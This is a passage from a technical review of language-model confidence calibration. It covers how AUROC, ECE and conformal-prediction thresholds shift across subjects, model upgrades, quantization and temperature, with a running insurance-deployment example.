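A subject's score can also change when the company moves to a newer model, and a higher AUROC doesn't always mean that the new model is better at giving its errors low confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 with a confidence of 60 and 80 with a confidence of 95, and gives 95 to all its right answers. Its AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. A new version corrects 60 of the 80 high-confidence errors and changes nothing else. Half of the remaining 40 errors now have low confidence, so the AUROC rises to 0.75, although the model gives low confidence to the same 20 answers as before.

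Cacioli calls this "error removal" and uses "monitoring gain" for cases where the new model still makes the errors but is less confident in them. To tell the two apart, Cacioli looked at questions the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

| Change of model | Overall AUROC | Confident errors by older model | Corrected by newer model | Change in confidence where still wrong |
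|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |

Google's Gemma improved mostly by removing errors, but it also made 32 new ones, with an average confidence of 91. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 shows a monitoring gain. Opus 4.7 got 31 questions wrong that Opus 4.1 had answered correctly, and its average confidence on them was 72. A company that upgraded to either model would see fewer errors, but only a confidence threshold for Opus would help much against the new ones.

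Confidence should fall somewhat on answers selected for their high confidence, but it didn't fall between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation. It is less clear what Opus 4.5 learned. Its confidence fell by about eight points both on the errors it repeated and on those it corrected, so it may have become better at recognizing hard questions but not at telling which of them it had answered correctly.

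### Medicine

Tests in medicine suggest that a question's difficulty can matter more than its subject. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence could be used to decide when to look up medical documents before answering. The study measured how well token-probability confidence separated right from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, on three sets of 500 questions.

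| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72% | 0.78 |
| Health and biology | 81% | 0.89 |
| Specialist medicine | 15% | 0.51 |

Looking up documents for every specialist question raised accuracy from 15% to 26%, but the model's confidence was not a useful guide to which questions needed a lookup. The AUROC on these questions ranged from 0.39 to 0.51 across the paper's analyses, where 0.5 is chance.

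She and colleagues then asked five newer models to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set. Three of them had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.87 on the licensing exam but only 0.53 to 0.61 on the specialist questions. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored no higher than 0.54 on either. DeepSeek's licensing score is unreliable because the model made only eight errors on that exam. The specialist scores are more reliable because each model made between 85 and 139 errors. The specialist questions had ten options instead of four, which may account for part of the drop. Still, a company with one rule for "medical questions" would be applying it both to questions where confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones and to questions where it barely does.

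Other medical studies suggest the same. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) used questions about medical images. Every method scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on a hard set where accuracy was about 20%, although the study's own method reached 0.88 and 0.93 on another set. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no relationship between stated confidence and accuracy when models answered questions about radiology reports. The highest correlation was 0.124.

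Differences in calibration are easier to act on. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties. The average ECE ran from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A separate formula or threshold could correct that overconfidence. But a model's accuracy on 100 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the best and worst of 20 specialties would differ noticeably by chance even if all were equal. Boie and colleagues did not test for significance or control for difficulty.

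Two studies found less variation between subjects. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as questions became more specialized, but confidence ranked answers about equally well. That result uses the best method for each combination of model and question set, which an operator would not know in advance. *HalluHard* (2026) used the same templates to ask short questions in several subjects, some about obscure things and some about invented ones. With the type of knowledge held fixed, the rate of made-up answers did not seem to depend on the subject. Much of the apparent difference between subjects may therefore come from how hard or obscure the questions are.

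### Law

A confidence threshold that separates right from wrong answers equally well in two subjects can still be safe in only one of them, because the system may be less accurate in the other. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on legal research and counted an answer as a pass only if it met every criterion. The average pass rate was 44.2% in health law and 14.9% in family law. If a threshold released 85% of the passing answers and 40% of the failing ones in both areas, about 37% of the released answers would be faulty in health law and 73% in family law. Across the whole benchmark, the pass rate also varied by question type, from 20% for questions that required agents to reconcile several authorities to 30% for the others.

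The form of the task can matter as much as the field. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to pick the correct court holding from a list. When the list had no correct holding, the model still chose a holding 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Withholding every answer below 90% confidence helped considerably, but the researchers point out that finding such a threshold requires labeled examples. A company that had tested only questions with a correct option would not have found this threshold.

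Separate rules can help in law when there are enough cases to set them. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, used the facts of 1,000 cases to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The court had found one in 90% of the cases, so a system could look accurate while missing most of the cases without a violation. Saka, who works at a legal AI company, set a separate confidence threshold for each outcome. The tuned system was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided alone and passed 96.3% of its potential errors to a lawyer, but the published figures imply that it decided only about one case in six. The results also provide little evidence about language models, which scored only 200 of the cases and ranked them about as well as a simple count of words did.

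Published tests can also help a company choose a model for each subject. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models in six fields, including law and health, allowing them to decline to answer and deducting points for errors. The leading models across these fields came from three different developers. But a company will often find no suitable figures, since *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of medical studies, found that only a minority reported calibration.

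### Setting rules by group

Subject is not always the best way to group questions. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) corrected confidence scores separately for each topic and then looked for remaining errors. Among computer-security answers with a corrected confidence of 70 to 80%, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But only 50% of these answers were right when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. Confidence was too high in the first group and too low in the second, so the errors canceled out in the topic's average.

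The same researchers fitted corrections to different groupings of answers by the model Qwen3-8B and compared Brier scores (lower is better) on new questions.

| Correction fitted to | MMLU | PopQA (short factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.148 |
| Each topic | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Correcting by topic helped on both MMLU and PopQA. Correcting by features of the reasoning helped more on MMLU and less on PopQA, and combining the two worked best. A company can use this approach only if it can read the model's reasoning, and it still needs labeled answers for every group.

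*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for each group of questions. It tested three small models, mainly on school science questions grouped by difficulty, and allowed a 10% error rate among released answers. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, a single threshold broke this limit in up to 47% of trials. With an unchanged mix, separate thresholds kept two of the models within the limit in all 500 trials, but one of them, Qwen3-4B, released only 48% of its answers instead of 85%. Its released answers had a 1.8% error rate, so the method was much stricter than necessary. The difficulty groups were based on the model's own confidence, although a single threshold also failed when another model's scores defined the groups.

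The insurance company can avoid much of this by measuring the error rate among the answers it would release, instead of trying to get a precise AUROC for each subject. If it checked 400 such answers in each subject, it would expect error rates of 3.8% (±1.9 points) for cars and 9.5% (±2.9 points) for travel, which is enough to justify treating the two differently.

Small subjects will take longer to collect enough checked answers. Even if the company found no errors, it would need to check 29 released answers to be 95% sure that the error rate was below 10%, and 59 to be 95% sure that it was below 5%. For the same assurance in five subjects at once, it would need at least 44 answers in each for the 10% limit. Until a subject has that many checked answers, employees should keep reading everything the assistant writes about it.

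## Does a subject-by-subject profile survive a change of numerical precision?

Suppose the insurance company has checked enough answers to set separate rules for car and travel insurance. To save money, its engineers then replace the model with a compressed copy that stores each weight in about five bits instead of 16. The rules still make sense only if the copy, like the original, flags its errors about cars much better than its errors about travel.

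The most direct evidence comes from two linked studies by Cacioli, who concluded that a model's M-ratio profile doesn't carry over from one precision to another, while its AUROC profile does. The M-ratio result probably reflects the measure itself more than the effect of compression, and the AUROC result depends on the order of just four scores.

### The first profile

In the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, from March 2026, Cacioli calculated M-ratios for four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The trivia questions came from TriviaQA and included 1,248 on history and politics, 1,167 on arts and literature, 667 on geography and 634 on science and technology. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of the answer. All four models ran in the compressed format Q5_K_M, which uses roughly five bits per weight.

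The weakest subject differed from model to model. The results did not pass the test for subject differences that Cacioli had registered in advance, so these differences might have been due to chance. If they were real, each model would need its own remedy.

### Training the weak subject

In a follow-up experiment in April 2026, Cacioli used such a profile to guide training. The experiment trained one of the four models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to give a stronger confidence signal in its weakest subject, as measured by M-ratio. If the diagnosis was sound, this should have worked better than the same amount of training without regard to subject, and better than the same training aimed at the wrong subject. Cacioli fixed four hypotheses and the rules for judging them before the training began, and all four results were null.

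The training did change the model's confidence. In science, the gap between the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers doubled from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d′ fell by 0.118. This can happen because the gap between averages doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. With ten right answers, for example, raising the log-probability of one by 0.76 would add 0.076 to the gap, but the other nine would overlap with the wrong answers as much as before.

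Cacioli then traced the failure to a mismatch in numerical precision. The diagnosis came from the five-bit copy of the model, but the training and final tests used the 16-bit version (f16), so the training might have targeted a weakness that the 16-bit version did not have.

### The same questions at two precisions

To check this, Cacioli compared the two versions on the same 3,000 questions. Some subjects changed places dramatically.

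| | Five bits (Q5_K_M) | 16 bits (f16) |
|---|---|---|
| M-ratio, arts and literature | 0.606 (lowest of four) | 1.542 (highest of four) |
| M-ratio, geography | 1.210 | 0.798 |
| d′, science and technology | 0.365 | 0.461 |
| Subject with the lowest Type-2 AUROC | Science | Science |

Cacioli reported a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio profiles and 1.00 between the two AUROC profiles. The proposed explanation is that compression changes d′ by different proportions in different subjects, which affects M-ratio because it is meta-d′ divided by d′. In science, d′ is 26% higher at 16 bits. If meta-d′ had stayed the same, this difference would have lowered the M-ratio by about a fifth. Cacioli advises using AUROC whenever the diagnosis and the deployment may run at different precisions.

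The figure of 0.00 can't be right. With four subjects, the rank correlation is

1 − (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ 10

Arts and literature moved up three ranks, from last to first, which adds 9 to the sum of squared rank differences. The other three subjects must together move down three ranks, which adds at least 3 more. The sum is therefore at least 12 and the correlation at most −0.2, the value the published ranks give. The error hardly affects the conclusion, because four subjects are far too few to distinguish −0.2 from zero.

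For the same reason, the perfect AUROC correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Four subjects can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated profiles would match by chance once in 24 times. Cacioli also made the comparison only after the planned experiment had failed, when it was possible to pick out whichever measure happened to agree. The order is also fragile, because history and geography were only 0.004 apart at 16 bits. If a few different answers had reversed those two, the correlation would have dropped to 0.80. That would still favor AUROC over M-ratio, so the advice may well be sound, but the published comparison isn't enough to establish it.

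The strongest evidence against the M-ratio profile comes from a test that changed the questions but not the precision. Science went from the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects (0.788) to the highest (1.352). If new questions alone can change the profile this much, there may have been no stable profile for compression to rearrange.

Sampling error alone could produce swings this large when d′ is small. If a model gives 300 right and 300 wrong answers in a subject, the standard error of d′ is about 0.10, so a true value of 0.4 could easily be estimated as anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Dividing a meta-d′ of 0.4 by 0.2 and by 0.6 gives M-ratios of 2.0 and 0.67. The actual swings would be somewhat smaller, because errors in meta-d′ and d′ are partly correlated.

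Comparing the two precisions on the same questions is better than using two separate samples, because it removes chance differences between the question sets. But it doesn't make the ratio itself more stable. A modest number of answers that change from right to wrong, or shift in probability, can still move a small d′ enough to reorder four subjects.

### One signal divided by itself

A deeper problem with M-ratio is that its d′ should come from a choice between two options, such as "clockwise" and "counterclockwise", and an open trivia question involves no such choice. Cacioli's first analysis instead treated right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus and used the model's log-probability to tell them apart. An answer with a high log-probability counted as a "hit" if it was right and a "false alarm" if it was wrong.

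But those are the same two rates that make up the AUROC curve. If the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with peaks d′ apart, one can calculate the AUROC directly. Take a random right answer and a random wrong one. The difference between them has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that the right answer scores higher is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

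where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For a model with a d′ of 1.386, this is Φ(0.98) = 0.836. The AUROC that Cacioli reported for it was 0.838.

So d′ already measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ came from the same log-probabilities, sorted into several levels. The M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, therefore compared two summaries of the same confidence signal, and a value of 0.7 no longer meant that 30% of the evidence behind the answers was missing from that signal.

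If the bell curves were equally wide, the ratio would always be close to 1. When their widths differ, the ratio departs from 1 even if no evidence is lost. Suppose the log-probabilities of right answers have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on some scale, while those of wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. With the dividing line at 0, z(hit rate) is 1 and z(false-alarm rate) is 0, so d′ is 1. With the line at 1, the values are 0 and −1.25, so d′ is 1.25. The same signal therefore gives a different d′ depending on where the analyst puts the line, and dividing one d′ by the other gives 0.8 or 1.25.

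Cacioli reached the same conclusion and removed M-ratio from the second version of the paper. Across models, the old M-ratios closely tracked the relative widths of the bell curves, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This also undermines the April study's account of what compression did. The jump in M-ratio from 0.606 to 1.542 might reflect a change in the shape of the curves or noise, but it can't show that the model became better at using its evidence about arts and literature.

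The measure is still useful. Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d′ for AI systems "whenever possible", although they acknowledge that researchers have disputed whether M-ratio is independent of d′. An insurance assistant that decides whether a claim is covered makes a genuine two-way choice, so the company could calculate an M-ratio for that task.

### The corrected profile

The revised paper replaces M-ratio with a measure that does not require a two-way choice. An observer who knows only the model's overall accuracy is uncertain whether a given answer is right. If the model is right 60% of the time, this uncertainty is 0.97 bits, close to the one-bit maximum of a coin toss. The measure is the share of this uncertainty removed by seeing the model's confidence. A score of 0 means the confidence is uninformative, and 1 means the observer can tell from it whether each answer is right.

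A later revision also corrected the grading, which had marked many right answers wrong, especially those of the wordiest model. It added two subjects missing from the earlier tables. These are the corrected scores, all from the five-bit copies.

| Subject | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Base | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
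| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

Science is now the weakest subject for all four models. The earlier finding that each model had its own weak subject no longer holds, which removes the main reason for treating the models separately. The Metacognitive Profile Atlas similarly found that stated confidence worked relatively poorly on natural science across 33 models. Some of the closer rankings may still change, because about 18% of the answers the corrected grader rejects are right. For example, Gemma's results for science and geography are only 0.005 apart.

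A weakness in science that models share would be more likely to persist after compression than a quirk of one model, since a shared weakness presumably comes from the questions. But nobody has yet repeated the corrected analysis at 16 bits.

### How much precision a confidence signal needs

Studies that ignore subject areas show more clearly how compression affects confidence. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared five levels of precision on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It tested two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

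| Bits per weight | 0.6B: accuracy / average confidence | 0.6B: ECE / AUROC | 1.7B: accuracy / average confidence | 1.7B: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49% / 68% | 0.18 / 0.69 | 67% / 91% | 0.24 / 0.78 |
| 8 | 49% / 67% | 0.18 / 0.68 | 67% / 91% | 0.24 / 0.78 |
| 6 | 51% / 68% | 0.17 / 0.69 | 68% / 93% | 0.24 / 0.78 |
| 4 | 35% / 68% | 0.33 / 0.56 | 62% / 90% | 0.28 / 0.75 |
| 3 | 25% / 77% | 0.51 / 0.50 | 27% / 62% | 0.35 / 0.50 |

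Neither calibration nor discrimination changed much down to six bits. At four bits, the smaller model's confidence was close to useless, while the larger model's had worsened only a little. At three bits, both models were practically guessing. The smaller model's average confidence was 68% at both 16 and four bits, although its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, so a company that monitored only average confidence would have missed the drop.

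Part of the damage came from a tendency to pick the same letter regardless of the options' content. Spreading the smaller model's answers evenly across A, B, C and D would require changing 15% of them at 16 bits and 53% at four bits. Khan and colleagues countered this tendency by asking each question four times with the options in rotated positions and averaging the probabilities. At four bits, this lowered the smaller model's ECE from 0.33 to 0.09 and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66, but it required four runs per question.

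These figures probably overstate the damage at four bits for a typical commercial system. The researchers simulated the simplest kind of quantization, which rounds each weight to the nearest available value, and more careful methods do less damage. Larger models may also tolerate rounding better, as the comparison between these two models suggests. The study did not test five bits, the precision used in Cacioli's experiments.

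Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, tested more careful four-bit methods on all 72 combinations of eight models (up to 8 billion weights) and nine question sets. Depending on the method, ECE was worse than at full precision in 58% to 67% of the combinations. Accuracy fell in 76% to 85%, and the Brier score, which also reflects accuracy, got worse in 78% to 86%. Four-bit compression thus tends to harm calibration in models of this size, but an operator can't predict whether it will in a particular case.

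### Which answers change

Yang and colleagues also explain which answers compression is likely to flip. A model gives each option a score before converting the scores into probabilities. The answer can change only if rounding shifts the difference between the best option's score and the runner-up's by more than the original margin between them. It stays the same if no option's score moves by more than half that margin. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the margin is only 0.04, so a shift of 0.02 in each score could change the answer. With 0.95 and 0.05, the margin is 2.94, so the answer stays the same if each score shifts by less than 1.47.

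This is reassuring for anyone who uses a confidence threshold, because the answers most likely to flip already had low confidence. But the confidence can change even when the answer doesn't. In an illustrative example from Yang and colleagues, compression turns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 into 0.95 and 0.05. The insurance company would have sent that answer to an employee before compression, but would send it straight to the customer afterward.

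Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared copies of Qwen3-0.6B on about 8,400 multiple-choice questions. An eight-bit copy gave a different answer from the 16-bit original on 5% of the questions, although their accuracy was almost identical (49.5% and 49.6%). A six-bit copy differed from the eight-bit copy on about 16%, again with almost no change in accuracy.

If uncertain answers are the ones that flip, disagreement between two copies of a model might warn of errors. Khan and T tested this idea and found it added almost nothing. The eight-bit copy's own probabilities predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.682, and the best measure of disagreement with a lower-precision copy scored 0.684. Asking the eight-bit copy again with the options shifted by one position worked better, at 0.732. Disagreement with a three-bit copy scored 0.41, which is worse than chance, because that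 copy answered almost at random and so disagreed most strongly with the answers in which the eight-bit copy was most confident.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Much larger models show the same pattern of stable accuracy and changing answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected public test records for compressed models and their originals, ranging from 1.3 to 405 billion weights. It made 1,707 comparisons, each between one pair of models on one test. It recorded whether each answer was right, but not the model's confidence.

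The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but a median of 12% of questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes mostly cancelled out. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

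Newer compressed models, released by a single company and based on Llama 3.1, changed fewer answers. The median was 4.8% of questions, while accuracy changed by 0.9 points. In both the older and the newer models, the percentage of answers that changed was about five times the change in accuracy, so a small change in accuracy is still an equally poor guide to how many answers changed.

Even 4.8% could matter to the insurance company. Its assistant got 100 of 1,000 travel questions wrong, and the threshold let 80 of those errors through. Suppose the compressed copy corrects 24 of the 100 errors and makes 24 new ones. Accuracy is still 90%, but about 61 errors will reach customers if the copy has low confidence in all the new ones, and about 85 will if it has high confidence in all of them. The argument about margins suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth, but the company has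 to check the copy's confidence in the new errors to find out.

Singh also works out how many questions one needs to show that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. The number depends on the share of questions whose result changes (c) and the largest difference in accuracy one is prepared to ignore (m):

questions needed = 6.18 × c ÷ m²

Singh intends this to give an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models differ by less than m, with a 5% risk of wrongly confirming it when the true difference is m. But the test has to rule out both a loss and a gain of m, and the 80% applies to each separately, so the chance of ruling out both is only about 60%. Raising it to 80% takes a factor of 8.56 instead of 6.18. For a margin of two percentage points, the company would need about 1,030 questions if 4.8% of the results change and 2,570 if 12% do. To rule out a two-point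 loss of accuracy in any one subject, it would need that many questions in each. Cacioli's 3,000 questions average 750 per subject, and AUROC and M-ratio are harder to measure than accuracy.

Two copies of a model compressed to the same number of bits can still differ, because many compression methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a sample of mostly borderline cases best preserved a model's decisions about whether a passage contained an answer, while samples with fewer of them did better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Singh compared two popular four-bit methods, and in five of eight tests, drawing a different sample from the same source could change which was more accurate. Two four-bit copies of the same model may therefore need different thresholds.

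Salem and colleagues fitted a new threshold at each precision. They tested three small models on school science questions at 16, eight and four bits, and the error rate among released answers stayed below the chosen limit at every precision. An apparent irregularity at eight bits disappeared when they ran more than 50 trials. The number of answers released was less stable. At four bits, Google's Gemma became less certain and withheld more answers, so a company using it would save on computing but pay its employees to check more of the work. A threshold carried over from the 16-bit model would not have had the same protection against exceeding the error limit. Prediction sets, which list several candidate answers instead of one, can also fail when the setups are mixed.

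## Do temperature, reasoning and further training change what confidence means?

A company can change what a confidence of 90% means without compressing its model. It might lower the temperature so that customers who ask the same question get the same answer, allow the model more reasoning, or switch to a version with further training. Temperature is the simplest case, because it changes the probabilities by a known formula and doesn't change what the model has learned. The most detailed evidence about temperature comes from prediction sets.

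### Lists that should contain the right answer

Suppose the insurance assistant has to decide which of ten policy clauses settles a customer's question. It could name one clause, or list every clause with a high enough probability and let an employee choose. Conformal prediction is a method for setting the cut-off so that the list contains the right clause in, say, 90% of cases.

The company starts with 99 questions whose answers it knows. It scores each question as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, sorts the scores, and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. For a new question, it lists every clause with a score at or below that threshold. With n labeled questions and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

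The guarantee holds because the score of the new question's right answer is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, provided the question is of the same kind as the other 99 and the model runs in the same way. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the list includes the right clause. This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The model doesn't have to be well calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

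Researchers call the share of lists that contain the right answer "coverage". In work on selective answering, "coverage" instead means the share of answers released. The 90% is an average over all questions, so the company can't assume that 90% of its one-clause lists are right.

### A threshold from another temperature

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested whether a threshold set to give 90% coverage in one setup still does so in another, with the same model, prompt and kind of questions. They used eight models with 1.5 to about 7 billion weights, and 12 setups that combined three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). They call a change in the scores that comes only from the setup "inference-time model shift".

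The table shows coverage at four bits and a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the eight models. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and CommonsenseQA questions have five. The answer in DBpedia-14 is one of 14 categories, and in MobileActions it is the phone function needed to carry out a request.

| Questions | Threshold from the same setup | Threshold from another setup, average | Threshold from the worst other setup |
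|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The MMLU-Pro result is too large to be due to chance, since each model answered 8,000 test questions in each of three random splits. It would also be easy to miss in practice, because the wrong thresholds produced lists with an average of 4.0 options instead of 7.1, and an employee who saw the shorter lists might well think the assistant had improved.

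An example with two options shows how this happens. The software divides each option's raw score, or logit, by the temperature before it converts the scores into probabilities. If one option trails the other by g logits at temperature T, its probability is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(g/T))

Suppose a model is choosing between two options, and the right answer's logit is 2 lower than the wrong answer's. At a temperature of 2, the right answer has a probability of 0.27, so its conformal score is 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 0.02 and its score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.75 therefore keeps the right answer in the list at the higher temperature and drops it at the lower one, although the logit gap is the same.

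A release threshold has the same problem. An answer that leads by 2 logits has a confidence of 73% at a temperature of 2 and 98% at 0.5, so it passes the insurance company's 90% rule only at the lower temperature.

A temperature mismatch can lengthen the lists as well as shorten them. If the right answer leads by 2 logits, its conformal score is 0.27 at a temperature of 2 and 0.02 at 0.5. Lowering the temperature lowers the scores of right answers that the model ranked first and raises the scores of those it ranked behind another option. On hard questions, the 90th percentile falls among right answers that the model didn't rank first, so a threshold set at a high temperature is too strict at a low one. When the model gets more than 90% of the questions right, the 90th percentile falls among answers it ranked first, and the threshold is too loose instead.

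This probably explains the most extreme result in the study. On DBpedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B at four bits and a temperature of 0.5 had 94.6% coverage with thresholds from other setups, which is above the target. Averaged over all four temperatures, its coverage was 56.7%, and only 22.0% with the worst threshold at each temperature. The worst threshold at 0.5 still gave 88.1%, so the published averages imply that the worst thresholds at the other three temperatures gave almost zero coverage, because nearly all the lists were empty.

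Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and precision can each cause such failures alone. Their averages support this better for temperature than for precision, because the average for each setup in use covers thresholds from all 11 others, nine of which differ in temperature. One experiment fixes the temperature in use at 0.5, but nine of the 11 thresholds still come from setups at other temperatures, so the poor coverage there may still come mostly from temperature. The models were also small, and a list of seven options out of ten is little help even when it meets its target.

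### One threshold for every setup

If the company doesn't know which setup will produce an answer, it can calculate a threshold for each possible setup and always use the largest, a method called max-threshold calibration. The largest threshold is at least as high as the right one for the current setup, so the list contains everything the right threshold would have included and perhaps more. Coverage therefore stays at 90% or above in every setup the company tested, but it could fall below 90% in an untested setup, such as a temperature of 0.2.

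The cost is longer lists. The figures are averages over the eight models at four bits.

| Questions and temperature in use | Options listed with the matching threshold | Options listed with the largest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, average of four temperatures | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, average of four temperatures | 2.0 | 3.8 |

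At a temperature of 0.5 the remedy changes little, because the largest threshold on these questions usually comes from that temperature. At higher temperatures it lets far too many answers into the lists. Coverage rises to about 97% or 98%, and the average CommonsenseQA list includes nearly four of the five options.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also set a single threshold using answers from all 12 setups mixed together. This guarantees 90% coverage only on average across that mixture. On MMLU-Pro at four bits and a temperature of 0.5, coverage was 68.6%. Another method used the model's probabilities to guess which setups might have produced them. It restored coverage, but its MMLU-Pro lists were even longer than those from the largest threshold (8.6 options versus 7.5).

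When only the temperature changes, a company that controls its own model can calculate the confidence signal at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature it uses to generate the answers. This takes less work than the max-threshold method, which is more useful when the setup is hidden or when no formula can undo the change, as with quantization.

### What a change of temperature leaves alone

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about temperature. They used 100 answers per question to estimate "expected accuracy", which is how often a model would get the question right if it answered many times. They tested three models on trivia, school mathematics and MMLU, running each model at its developer's recommended temperature and at a half and a quarter of that.

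Average expected accuracy stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of its value at the recommended temperature. The ranking of the confidence signals by Brier score also stayed mostly the same. The largest exception was the stated confidence of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on trivia.

| gpt-oss-20b on trivia | Temperature 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected accuracy | 65.1% | 66.3% | 65.7% |
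| Brier score, stated confidence | 0.120 | 0.163 | 0.186 |
| Brier score, recalibrated stated confidence | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.098 |
| Brier score, probe on the model's activations | 0.103 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

These Brier scores compare confidence with expected accuracy instead of with whether one answer is right. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 gets a perfect score of 0. Its ordinary Brier score would average 0.21, because each answer is either right or wrong.

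Accuracy on individual questions can change much more than the average does. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.25, it would pick the right one 97% of the time. On a question it used to get right 30% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 3%, and the two changes would cancel out in the average. For gpt-oss-20b on trivia, expected accuracy per question changed by about 14 percentage points (root mean square) between the highest and lowest temperatures. This helps explain why its Brier scores got worse. It probably doesn't fully explain the result for stated confidence, whose score worsened by 0.066 over that range, while the score for random confidence would have worsened by only 0.025.

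The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Doula and Mühlhäuser apply a fixed cut-off to probabilities that the temperature directly rescales. The signals that Yang and colleagues tested don't come from the rescaled probabilities of the answer. The probe, for example, uses the model's activations on the question before the model has chosen any words. Yang and colleagues also left repeated sampling out of their temperature test, although agreement between samples depends heavily on temperature. They tested no temperature above 1, while Doula and Mühlhäuser went up to 2.

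After changing the temperature, the company can expect its assistant to be about as accurate as before, and less reliable on the same questions. But the same cut-off on token probabilities or on agreement between samples may let through different answers.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning can change both the model's answer and its confidence in that answer. It also produces text the model can use when it states its confidence, such as a failed check or an alternative it couldn't rule out.

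*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same four underlying models, each with about 32 billion weights. Every model worked through a question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Three of the pairs had similar accuracy on trivia, so better answers can't explain why those three reasoning models improved on it.

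| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81% → 82% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
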